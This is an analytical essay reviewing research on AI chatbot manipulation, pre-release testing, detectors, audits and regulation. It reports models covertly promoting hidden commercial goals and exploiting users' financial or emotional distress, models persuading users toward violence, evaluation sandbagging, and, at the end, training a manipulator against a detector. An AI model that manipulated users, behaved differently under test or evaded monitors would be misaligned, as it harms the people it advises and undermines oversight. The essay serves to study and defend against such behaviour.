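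Campaigns' limited use of AI explains most of what happened in the midterms. Katie Harbath, a consultant who previously worked in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still very much at an experimental stage. The reach calculation also shows how little a few tens of thousands of conversations could do. But using AI more might not help campaigns proportionally. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with technology, told KIOS that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. If AI makes it cheaper to send texts and answer replies, voters may receive more texts and reply to fewer.

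There is also some evidence for small effects. Tadepalli is right that experiments remove obstacles that real persuaders face, and the results for presidential candidates suggest that people's firmest opinions move only slightly even without those obstacles. But this evidence is indirect, because no one knows how much a typical campaign conversation affects the voter. UK AISI, which funded the contests with debaters, accepts that real-world effects remain uncertain.

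Manipulation could more plausibly go undetected in private conversations than in advertisements. Journalists could watch the Trojan horse advertisement and opponents could mock it. Only the user and the company see what a chatbot says in a private chat, so outsiders cannot raise the public outcry that often exposes a dishonest campaign. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who tells her employer's chatbot about her burnout and debts, then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at reduced pay. If the chatbot exploited this information, no watchdog would see the conversation, and she might think she had received sensible advice.

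Linch's impression of the world is weak evidence about some kinds of persuasion, because it depends on what people have noticed and reported. It should count heavily against the idea that AI has been shifting opinion across whole countries by ten points, since polls would have shown such a change even if nobody could explain it, but much less against shifts of a point or two, or against influence on a small number of people whose conversations nobody else can read.

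## Can testing reveal manipulation before a system is released?

A developer that tests a chatbot before release can read every conversation, knows the chatbot's instructions, and can randomly assign people to different versions. The developer can therefore find out how often the model uses familiar manipulative tactics and whether it changed participants' decisions. But these tests cannot rule out manipulation by a method nobody thought to look for, or by a business that gives the model a hidden objective after release.

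### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran one of the fullest published tests, on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, investment and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided information. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

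Afterwards, participants could act on their views. People who had discussed a policy could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a civic group. People who had divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one could stake a further $1 on their choice. They believed they were risking or giving away real money, but the researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and invested none of the money.

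The percentages below come from the study's published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot. "Hardened their view" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with only a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
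| Policy: hardened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: hardened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: hardened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

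Gemini had its largest effects on investment, where it changed what people did with their bonus as well as what they said. On policy, it changed opinions and raised support for petitions, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. On health, the chatbot given only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews by other users.

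A good result in one subject is therefore weak evidence about another. Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between countries, especially between India and the other two, and concluded that developers should test a model wherever they expect people to use it. But they pooled the conditions for that comparison, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change their answers or give up a bonus, regardless of what they read.

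The study had no question about whether participants suspected a hidden goal. In the closest one, people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. On investment, the average was 3.8 for both the chatbot told to manipulate and the one with only a hidden goal, so people leaned towards agreeing even though the chatbot was secretly promoting one of the funds. On health, the chatbot told to manipulate scored 3.0, slightly higher than the other's 2.7.

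### Why counting tactics can mislead

On policy topics, telling Gemini to manipulate raised its use of the eight cues from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent of replies, but made no clear difference to how many people changed sides.

Suppose a developer released any model that used a cue in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies. The version with only a hidden goal would pass and the other would fail, although both changed about the same number of minds. A model that never used any of the eight cues might be just as influential.

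Influence without cues may be honest, because good evidence doesn't contain any. But counting cues can't distinguish a fair-minded adviser from the supplement chatbot that never mentions the grogginess, or from a chatbot that has found a tactic nobody has described, because all three would score zero.

Akbulut and colleagues say only that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy, and they are right to be careful. In conversations about health, telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent. Nobody knows whether manipulative cues caused the increase, because the researchers counted cues only in policy conversations, the only kind on which they had validated their automated judge. The evidence that propensity can fail to predict efficacy therefore comes from one model and one subject, policy.

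Some cues may even be counterproductive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Even familiar tactics are hard to count. The automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57 per cent of the time. Experts labelled a small sample of the harder replies, and their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the experts agreed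 more with the judge than with laypeople, but 0.15 is very low. If people can't agree on whether a reply contains a tactic that has been defined for them, they are unlikely to do better without a definition.

### Longer lists and simulated users

One response is to look for more tactics. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15, ranging from fabrication and false urgency to emotional blackmail and feigned weakness. The researchers tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as a user seeking comfort or advice on what to buy. In each situation, the model received a private instruction about its main objective and talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each tactic, for a maximum of 150.

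Four models averaged more than 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were also among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was equally capable but scored lower, which suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

Two of the 15 tactics, flatly denying facts and doubling down when challenged, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think ordinary safety training discourages such blatant behaviour, leaving models to use subtler tactics such as obfuscation. If so, models will gradually learn to avoid the tactics on any list based on manipulation that people already recognise. When researchers filtered out the simulated booking assistant's lies, it learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

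CogManip also measured how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Higher total manipulation scores were associated with much weaker resistance, a correlation of −0.89. This gives some support for counting tactics, but the correlation is between 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations. The pattern also did not hold for two of the three most common tactics, as "strategic sandbagging" was associated with slightly stronger resistance and "tactical deception" had no clear relation to it.

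The larger problem is that no person took part. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini's policy conversations with real people to its conversations with a model playing a participant. When told to manipulate, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 64.5 per cent of its replies to the simulated participant, more than twice the rate with real people. The researchers think simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They were also able to give Gemini more adversarial instructions when no human would read its replies. Either way, rates from simulated conversations are a poor predictor of how often users will encounter these cues.

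Simulated users are more useful for testing whether a model will try to persuade someone. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the research organisation FAR.AI in which researchers asked models to persuade a simulated user about 600 topics, from the claim that cake is better than pie to the claim that the user should abduct people for ransom. A separate model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, but the test did not measure whether the attempts worked.

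Many models tried to persuade users when instructed to, even on harmful topics. GPT-4o mini tried to convince the user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused in 10 to 40 per cent of cases on plainly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers briefly trained it on harmful examples.

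Kowal and colleagues have good reason to count attempts at persuasion rather than successes. No ethics board would let them test how many volunteers a chatbot could persuade to join a terrorist group, and even a very low success rate would matter if the chatbot spoke to millions of people. The test is also quick to repeat. After they reported their results to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 tried to argue for extreme actions less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

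But the test measures whether a model will comply with an openly harmful request. A retailer that wants to sell more of supplement B will not ask for anything so obvious. If its chatbot picks whichever honest-looking reply favours B, the judging model may not detect any attempt at persuasion.

### Measuring the outcome instead

Developers could also compare outcomes instead of looking for particular tactics. In the supplement case, they would randomly assign customers to a chatbot with the hidden objective or to the same chatbot with instructions to advise fairly, and compare what the two groups bought.

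This is the best available test for a novel strategy, since it works even if nobody has described the method. A similar design would work with experts as the targets. But researchers have to judge which outcomes are bad. If B were better for most people, a rise in sales would show that the advice was good. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with right answers, or by explaining the hidden objective afterwards and asking people whether they want to reverse their decision.

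Detecting small effects requires many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each of two groups. Repeating this for three subjects in three countries would take about 28,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues had roughly 370 people for each version in each of their nine experiments, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points but not one of 5.

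Kowal and colleagues call human experiments expensive, and they do cost more than automated tests. But paying 28,000 people £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £112,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Repeating the study for every new version is harder, because recruiting and debriefing thousands of people takes time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, cites more frequent releases as a reason to prefer tests that can keep up with them.

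Slow effects are harder to test for before release. A company can't learn from a 15-minute conversation how a year of daily advice would affect someone, and it is unlikely to delay a release for a year to find out.

Ethics limits what researchers can measure, however much money they have. A review board inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, reviewed Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and pass a quiz on it. Because the researchers could not cause real harm, they measured small changes with low stakes and treated them as a sign of larger risks. They could not ethically test whether someone who changes her choice between two invented supplements would also stop taking her heart medicine.

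### When the model behaves differently in a test

A developer also learns little from a test if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's framework uses the term sandbagging for responding significantly differently in an evaluation than in real conditions. A persuasion experiment could be easy to recognise, because the model might notice that the supplement doesn't exist or that hundreds of strangers are asking about the same two funds.

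Using human participants doesn't solve this, because if a model argues less forcefully whenever a conversation looks like an experiment, it will change fewer minds and the test will show a small effect. OpenAI lists two possible responses: finding ways to draw out the model's full ability, or assuming a cautious upper limit on what it can do. Neither is easy for persuasion, because nobody knows how persuasive a model could be at full ability. In mathematics, researchers can tell that a model is underperforming on a problem if it has solved harder ones.

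Developers could make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by basing them on real products and the kinds of questions customers ask. They could also give the new model to a limited group of customers and check whether it behaves as it did in testing, though this means releasing it to some people first. From then on, detection would have to rely on tools that watch for manipulation during conversations.

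A model that behaves well in testing can also change afterward. A business can give it new instructions, as the retailer did, or train it further on sales figures. Retraining can quickly remove a model's safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues showed with GPT-4o.

### What developers have committed to

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a specific threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The company told Axios that its new tests for the capability included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current wording, published in April 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale.

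Google says it will not externally release a model that reaches the threshold until an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The body must draw on a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google also recommends protecting the model's files against theft. The release rule is less strict because Google, when weighing the remaining risk, can take into account whether a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

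Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for it, so a reader can't tell whether moving 62 per cent of people to a different fund, compared with 35 per cent for the cards, would be close to it. Google DeepMind (2026) connects the Gemini study to the threshold, and the model card Google published with Gemini 3 Pro gave some of the study's results. But the newsletter frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework as a whole still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

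Google does not recommend stronger security, partly because it thinks society has viable defences against large-scale manipulation. It also expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly. The evidence that individuals recognise manipulation is too weak to support much confidence in those defences.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its Preparedness Framework. An early version included it as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It doesn't list persuasion as an area for further research either, although one listed area, a model's ability to act alone for long periods, includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

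OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly. An AI that gives slanted advice would usually cause harm slowly and through other people's decisions, and a new manipulation strategy is hard to measure because nobody can say in advance what it looks like.

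The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's explanation was that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already prohibits using them to manipulate political views, and that OpenAI builds in safeguards. He thought tracking persuasion was one of the original framework's best features, and that other companies' frameworks were worse without it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

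Usage policies are useful against customers who openly break them, but they are a poor substitute for measurement, because a company that doesn't test a model's influence may not know when someone is misusing it. I-COM's *OpenAI*, a short news summary, reports that OpenAI planned to rely on its terms of service and look for violations after release.

These commitments may soon change again. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The reported reasons were a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and a break-in by another OpenAI model, so it is unclear whether persuasion will return to the framework. On 1 September the company was still judging the new model against the existing version, as its *Path to Astra* shows.

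In 2024, Anthropic published work on measuring its models' persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues cite it, along with documents from Meta and OpenAI, as a sign that developers have begun to publicly address manipulation or related ideas. Measuring persuasiveness once is a much weaker commitment than promising to hold back a model that scores too highly.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

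Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The code emphasises influence that people are unaware of or could not reasonably detect. This is close to the concern about novel manipulation strategies, but researchers don't yet have a test for those strategies.

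Akbulut and colleagues think that both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. They argue that developers also need to examine the process, because a model's behaviour is what they can measure reliably before release. But in their own study, the behaviour they counted was a poor predictor of the results.

### Enforcing a ban on what people cannot perceive

A regulator can't rely on complaints to reveal a technique that nobody notices. It could begin with the company's records. The retailer's instruction to steer customers towards B is good evidence of its aim, and so are internal experiments comparing sales of B across versions of the chatbot. Records are less helpful if the chatbot learned the technique by being rewarded for sales. The retailer could then argue that nobody had designed it to manipulate anyone, and that nothing was subliminal because customers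 could read every word.

The regulator could answer part of that argument by measuring the effect. Suppose it required the retailer to assign 2,000 customers at random, half to the existing chatbot and half to one instructed to advise fairly. If 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second bought B, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and about 200 people would have bought B who otherwise would not have. The regulator could not identify any of them, but it would have evidence that the chatbot had changed customers' decisions.

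The test would still have to show that the chatbot had impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because enthusiastic but honest advice might also sell more of B. One way to check would be to tell buyers about the grogginess and the hidden instruction, then offer them a refund. If many more people returned B after buying it from the retailer's chatbot than from the fair one, they had probably lacked something they needed to know. But few people in the sponsored bookshop gave up their book after learning about the steering, so a refund test might understate the problem.

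Significant harm would be the hardest condition to prove in this case. A groggy morning probably doesn't qualify, although it might for a lorry driver. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The Act covers harm to groups as well as to individuals, so a regulator could argue this, but a court would have to decide how many small harms amount to a significant one. The ban is easier to apply to a chatbot that persuades people to stop taking necessary medicine or to gamble away their savings.

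## Can other AI systems and institutions detect what individuals miss?

Other AI systems can detect some manipulation that people miss, but so far mostly when it resembles manipulation that researchers have already described. Institutions can catch some of the rest by comparing many conversations or consulting someone independent. Both struggle most when a manipulator uses a new method on one person.

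### Practising deception in order to recognise it

Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed discovering manipulative methods before anyone uses them on the public. The proposal has three steps:

1. In a secure environment, researchers train a persuader, an AI system that tries to convince people of statements, some true and some false. It may manipulate people if that works.
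2. An analyser, a second AI system, studies the persuader's conversations and describes its manipulative methods in terms people can understand.
3. Researchers train simpler systems, called detectors, to recognise those methods and warn people when a chatbot uses them.

The researchers then train the persuader again, this time on people who have a detector helping them. Tricks the detector can recognise now tend to fail, so the persuader has to find others, which the analyser then studies. The researchers repeat this until the persuader stops finding new tricks, and start again with each new generation of AI. They release only the detector to the public.

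The researchers need to know the right answers, because otherwise they can't tell deception from good teaching. If a persuader convinces someone that a tax cut would raise wages, it may have informed or fooled her. When they know the answers, they can compare how the persuader argues for true and false statements. Davidson imagines a detector reporting that, in similar contexts, deceptive systems used a certain technique three times as often as truthful ones. That would be useful but far from proof. If one system in 100 were deceptive, seeing a system use the technique would raise the chance that it was deceptive from 1 to about 3 per cent.

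The manipulation methods an AI learns in tests may not include those used later. A persuader that practises on strangers with facts about history will probably learn general tricks, while an adviser slanting a defence contract might exploit details of that contract. Davidson suggests practising on statements similar to those the AI makes in real use, and on the people who actually supervise it. Someone would have to investigate each statement until it was clear whether it was true, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how it could work for philosophical questions, where people don't agree on the answers or on how to tell whether an argument is good. Many political questions have the same problem. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that habits learned on checkable questions might carry over to the others, but Wei Dai doubted that they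 would capture everything important.

Davidson also points out that a detector that searches text for tricks will miss an AI that manipulates by omission. A persuader that understands the purpose of the exercise might deliberately perform badly and hide its best methods. Some methods may also be impossible to explain to people, although the exercise could still reveal that they exist.

The exercise could also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, compared it to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If the persuader found a trick that worked on nearly everyone, criminals and politicians might learn it before the public had any defence. Davidson accepts that a leak could be harmful. The risk is smaller if the detector can recognise a trick without the public learning how to use it.

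### Do warnings protect people?

Davidson's third step requires software that recognises manipulation and people who respond sensibly to its warnings. Smith and colleagues tested how people respond to warnings using DISARM, the tool that 12 people had tried in an early version. In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject of their choice. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden objective, such as encouraging high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money.

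A notice after the chatbot's third reply warned 238 of the participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and participants could open a label to see the manipulative words, the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. People with the tool simply carried on with the conversation in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent.

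However, these warnings came from the chatbot itself, not from a detector. Before each reply, the chatbot chose whether to use one of 17 listed tactics, and DISARM displayed its choice. A real manipulator would not supply this information. Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two researchers had labelled 100 replies, and the model's agreement with them was at most 0.11, barely better than chance. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

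The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings about known tactics could achieve, but it did not test any tactic outside the list. No participants talked to an honest chatbot either, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would put people off good advice. A tool that labelled every reply manipulative might have protected these participants just as well.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a working detector, a separate language model that read each exchange. When the detector found one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a warning. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used each pattern once per task. For example, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

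Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7 per cent of the slanted suggestions, compared with 53.7 per cent for those who got warnings. A third group, who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, followed 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either other group. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 30 people.

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and people who got warnings did not flag significantly more. The warnings seem to have changed some choices without making people better at reporting manipulation. The detector's instructions defined all five patterns, so this experiment also involved only tactics its designers had described.

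### Can software recognise the manipulation?

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested detection on a problem much like the supplement case. They asked 15 language models to advise customers in 540 invented situations, each with two options. In one, an airline customer chose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. They first recorded which option a model preferred when it had no hidden goal, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one.

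Each customer also mentioned a personal circumstance. Some said money was extremely tight, while others asked the same question but said money was not an issue. Other pairs of messages concerned anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to consult. The researchers could therefore check whether a model used a vulnerability against the customer. They collected 619,600 replies, and two other language models labelled them. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

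Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. One told the airline customer to take the voucher "considering how tight things are right now". GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It promoted the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so developers can evidently build a model that mostly resists such instructions.

The researchers then trained detectors to judge whether a reply that promoted an option used the customer's circumstances to apply pressure (the method), and whether the promotion came from a hidden instruction or was something the model would have said anyway (the aim). When half the replies used the customer's circumstances, the best detector was right about the method 83 per cent of the time if it could read the customer's message as well as the reply. Language models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent.

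The table shows how well the detectors performed on replies unlike those they were trained on. A score of 100 means the detector always ranks a reply it should flag above one it should not, and a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Replies tested | Detecting the method | Detecting the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Same models and instructions as in training | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| New models with a plain instruction to promote an option | 91.7 | 93.7 |
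| New models told to hide the goal | 90.1 | 53.3 |
| Training models told to hide the goal by giving only plain facts | 90.6 | 48.0 |
| A vulnerability missing from training | 73.0 | Not reported |

In the last row, a detector trained on the same number of replies but covering all four vulnerabilities scored 84.0, 11 points higher than when one was left out. This comparison is the closest either DISARM or the customer study came to testing an unfamiliar tactic, because models tended to use a different tactic for each vulnerability. For instance, they offered anxious customers relief and told customers short of money that the cost was really a saving. But a salesperson would recognise all of these tactics, and the researchers had to define exploitation before anyone could label it. The result suggests that detectors lose some accuracy on unfamiliar versions of a known kind of manipulation,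 but it can't show how they would perform on a new kind.

The sharp drop in detecting the aim is more worrying for the supplement customer. When a model hid its goal behind plain facts, the detector did about as well as chance at telling whether the goal existed. Two people who tried to identify hidden goals in 50 covert replies did little better, at 56 and 66 per cent correct. Detectors trained on several other styles, including other ways of hiding a goal, did much better, scoring about 80 on the plain-facts style without having been trained on it. Sufficiently varied training may therefore help a detector recognise some new disguises.

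False alarms would still be a problem in everyday use. In a more natural mix, where 9.1 per cent of replies used the customer's circumstances to promote an option, the best detector caught 67 per cent of them and 65 per cent of its warnings were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the other replies. At the same error rates, if only 1 per cent of replies were exploitative, about one warning in six would be right. The detectors also missed more cases when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting their distress involve many of the same words.

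### Teaching people in advance

People who can't rely on software might learn to recognise manipulation themselves. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts how the psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. This is the idea that exposure to a weak version of a misleading argument helps people resist a strong one, much as a vaccine helps them resist a disease. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes lessons about particular false claims from lessons about techniques, such as scapegoating. A lesson about a technique can help with new claims that use it.

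Inoculation and advance warnings have a moderate benefit on average. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains in which these methods increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. That would be 8 or 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale where people's changes of belief have a standard deviation of 22 points. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them distrust everything.

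Recognising a technique doesn't always improve judgement, however. In five further studies with 7,286 people, inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but it didn't help them tell true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because a true story can be emotional too.

Lessons about manipulation techniques can be short and reach many people. One campaign ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million people saw. That figure doesn't measure whether the videos protected viewers from manipulation. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effect of one lesson lasts, and a country that relied on lessons would presumably have to repeat them.

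There is even less evidence on whether training transfers to unfamiliar tactics. Most inoculation research used posts and other fixed messages rather than conversations with a chatbot that adapts. In the trial with the animated dog, two other groups first read a briefing on the five patterns, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Neither group followed significantly fewer slanted suggestions than people who had no help, although the chatbot used exactly the patterns in the briefing, which should have been easier to resist than unfamiliar ones. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result gives no reason to expect protection against methods the briefing left out. The flossing experiment suggests that teaching people to ask what an adviser stands to gain might transfer better.

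### What institutions can check

Institutions can look for manipulation in ways that no single user can. An audit, in which someone independent reads a sample of private conversations, can detect a manipulative method and sometimes the aim. Davidson suggests investigating a random 100 cases very carefully. If a share $p$ of conversations is manipulative, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is:

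$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one in 100 conversations is manipulative, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one manipulative conversation. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if only one in 1,000 is manipulative. At that rate, auditors would need to sample about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of including one, and they would still have to recognise it. A random audit would probably miss a manipulator who targets only a few officials, so auditors should sample more heavily where the stakes are high.

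Audits also expose private conversations. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82 per cent of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a detector could eventually run on the user's own device, so that nobody else had to read the conversation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots. An auditor could then look up the retailer's instruction to promote supplement B instead of having to infer it. This works only if businesses register honestly, and it would miss any goal that a model acquired in training and nobody wrote down.

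Comparing a system's answers across users can reveal an aim that no single answer shows. An investigator could send the same question from many accounts and change one detail at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did when they changed what customers said about money. Davidson suggests describing a dispute between two groups to an AI, then changing which groups are involved and checking whether it consistently favours one. Comparing answers can also expose selective omission, because a fact left out of one person's answer may appear in another's. For example, a minister's staff could compare the advice she receives with what the same system tells an ordinary user.

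Such comparisons fail if the system slants its advice to everyone in the same way, or if it recognises the investigator's accounts. Some differences are legitimate, since a good adviser should give rich and poor customers different advice. Pooling users' complaints or comparing their behaviour can reveal an effect even when the answers they received look harmless, but only with enough users.

A second adviser can expose a misleading claim or a missing option by disagreeing with the first. The customer might ask another company's chatbot about B and learn about the grogginess. But two systems that share a source may both be wrong, like human advisers who have read the same summary. If the two systems disagree, the customer learns that something needs checking but not which system to believe. Davidson worries that when very persuasive systems debate each other, people may end up manipulated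 by both sides.

Delaying a decision gives the other checks time to work, though it doesn't detect manipulation by itself. It may also show how much of a change of mind was temporary, as most of AI's effect on opinion was in the contests with debaters. A government could require its leader to wait a week before acting on an AI's advice, and not to consult that system during the week, since that would give it more time to persuade her. She may still be convinced when the week ends. In an emergency a week may be far too long, so a manipulator would have a reason to make every decision look like an emergency.

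### The case for trustworthy AI advice

Carl Shulman, whose ideas influenced both Davidson and Barnes, thinks AI could do much more than catch manipulators. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he argues that trustworthy AI advisers could help governments and voters understand their problems better. Much of what politicians, scientists, journalists and officials do is thinking, so cheap and capable AI should be able to improve their work.

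Shulman's main example is COVID-19. Experts knew before 2020 that a coronavirus might cause the next pandemic, and he puts the economic damage at more than $10 trillion. He thinks good forecasts would have justified spending hundreds of billions on prevention. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials may have feared that reporting bad news would hurt their careers. An AI adviser that everyone trusted could have told them to report it, and they could have pointed to that advice if anyone blamed them. In the United States, it might have warned the president that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was blocking other organisations' tests while its own test was delayed.

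Shulman calls his imagined adviser "HonestGPT". Much of its value would come from everyone having access to its advice. A politician who spent heavily on an untested vaccine could cite that advice if the vaccine failed, and one who ignored it would look worse if things went wrong. Manipulating the public would also be harder, because voters could check a slanted claim against a source that people on all sides accepted.

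Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected first that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser is. He also objected that people might distrust the adviser despite an excellent record, and that politicians might want advice on winning rather than on what is true. For example, a party that expected to benefit from a slow vaccine programme could ask how to slow it down. Shulman replied to the first objection that some people already forecast events and understand policy better than others, so improvement must be possible. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the public could tell which adviser was better.

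Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and receives an answer that favours OpenAI. The answer might be correct, but they have an obvious reason to doubt it. He says society may need to put a lot of work into testing whether AI advice is as honest as claimed, and that its ability to do so has to grow faster than AI propaganda.

Agreement between rival AI systems could help people judge whether an answer is manipulative. Shulman imagines a conservative who distrusts official advice on vaccines but hears the same advice from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. If systems whose owners have different interests give the same answer, those interests are less likely to explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence on questions where the owners' interests coincide. For example, AI companies might all prefer lighter regulation of AI.

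An adviser can also earn trust through a public record of forecasts that anyone can check. But like the assistant Barnes imagined, it could forecast elections and epidemics accurately for years and still slant its advice on how to regulate its maker.

### Training against the detector

A manipulator who has a copy of a detector can use it to practise. Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of manipulative replies. If the manipulator drafts 20 of them and the detector judges each one independently, the chance that at least one gets past is:

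$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

On average, four of the 20 drafts would get past the detector, and the manipulator could send the most persuasive of them. In practice the drafts would resemble one another, so if the detector caught one, it would be more likely to catch the rest. But the manipulator could train its model on the drafts that got past. Davidson's cycle deliberately does much the same thing, but the defenders see every new trick and improve the detector.

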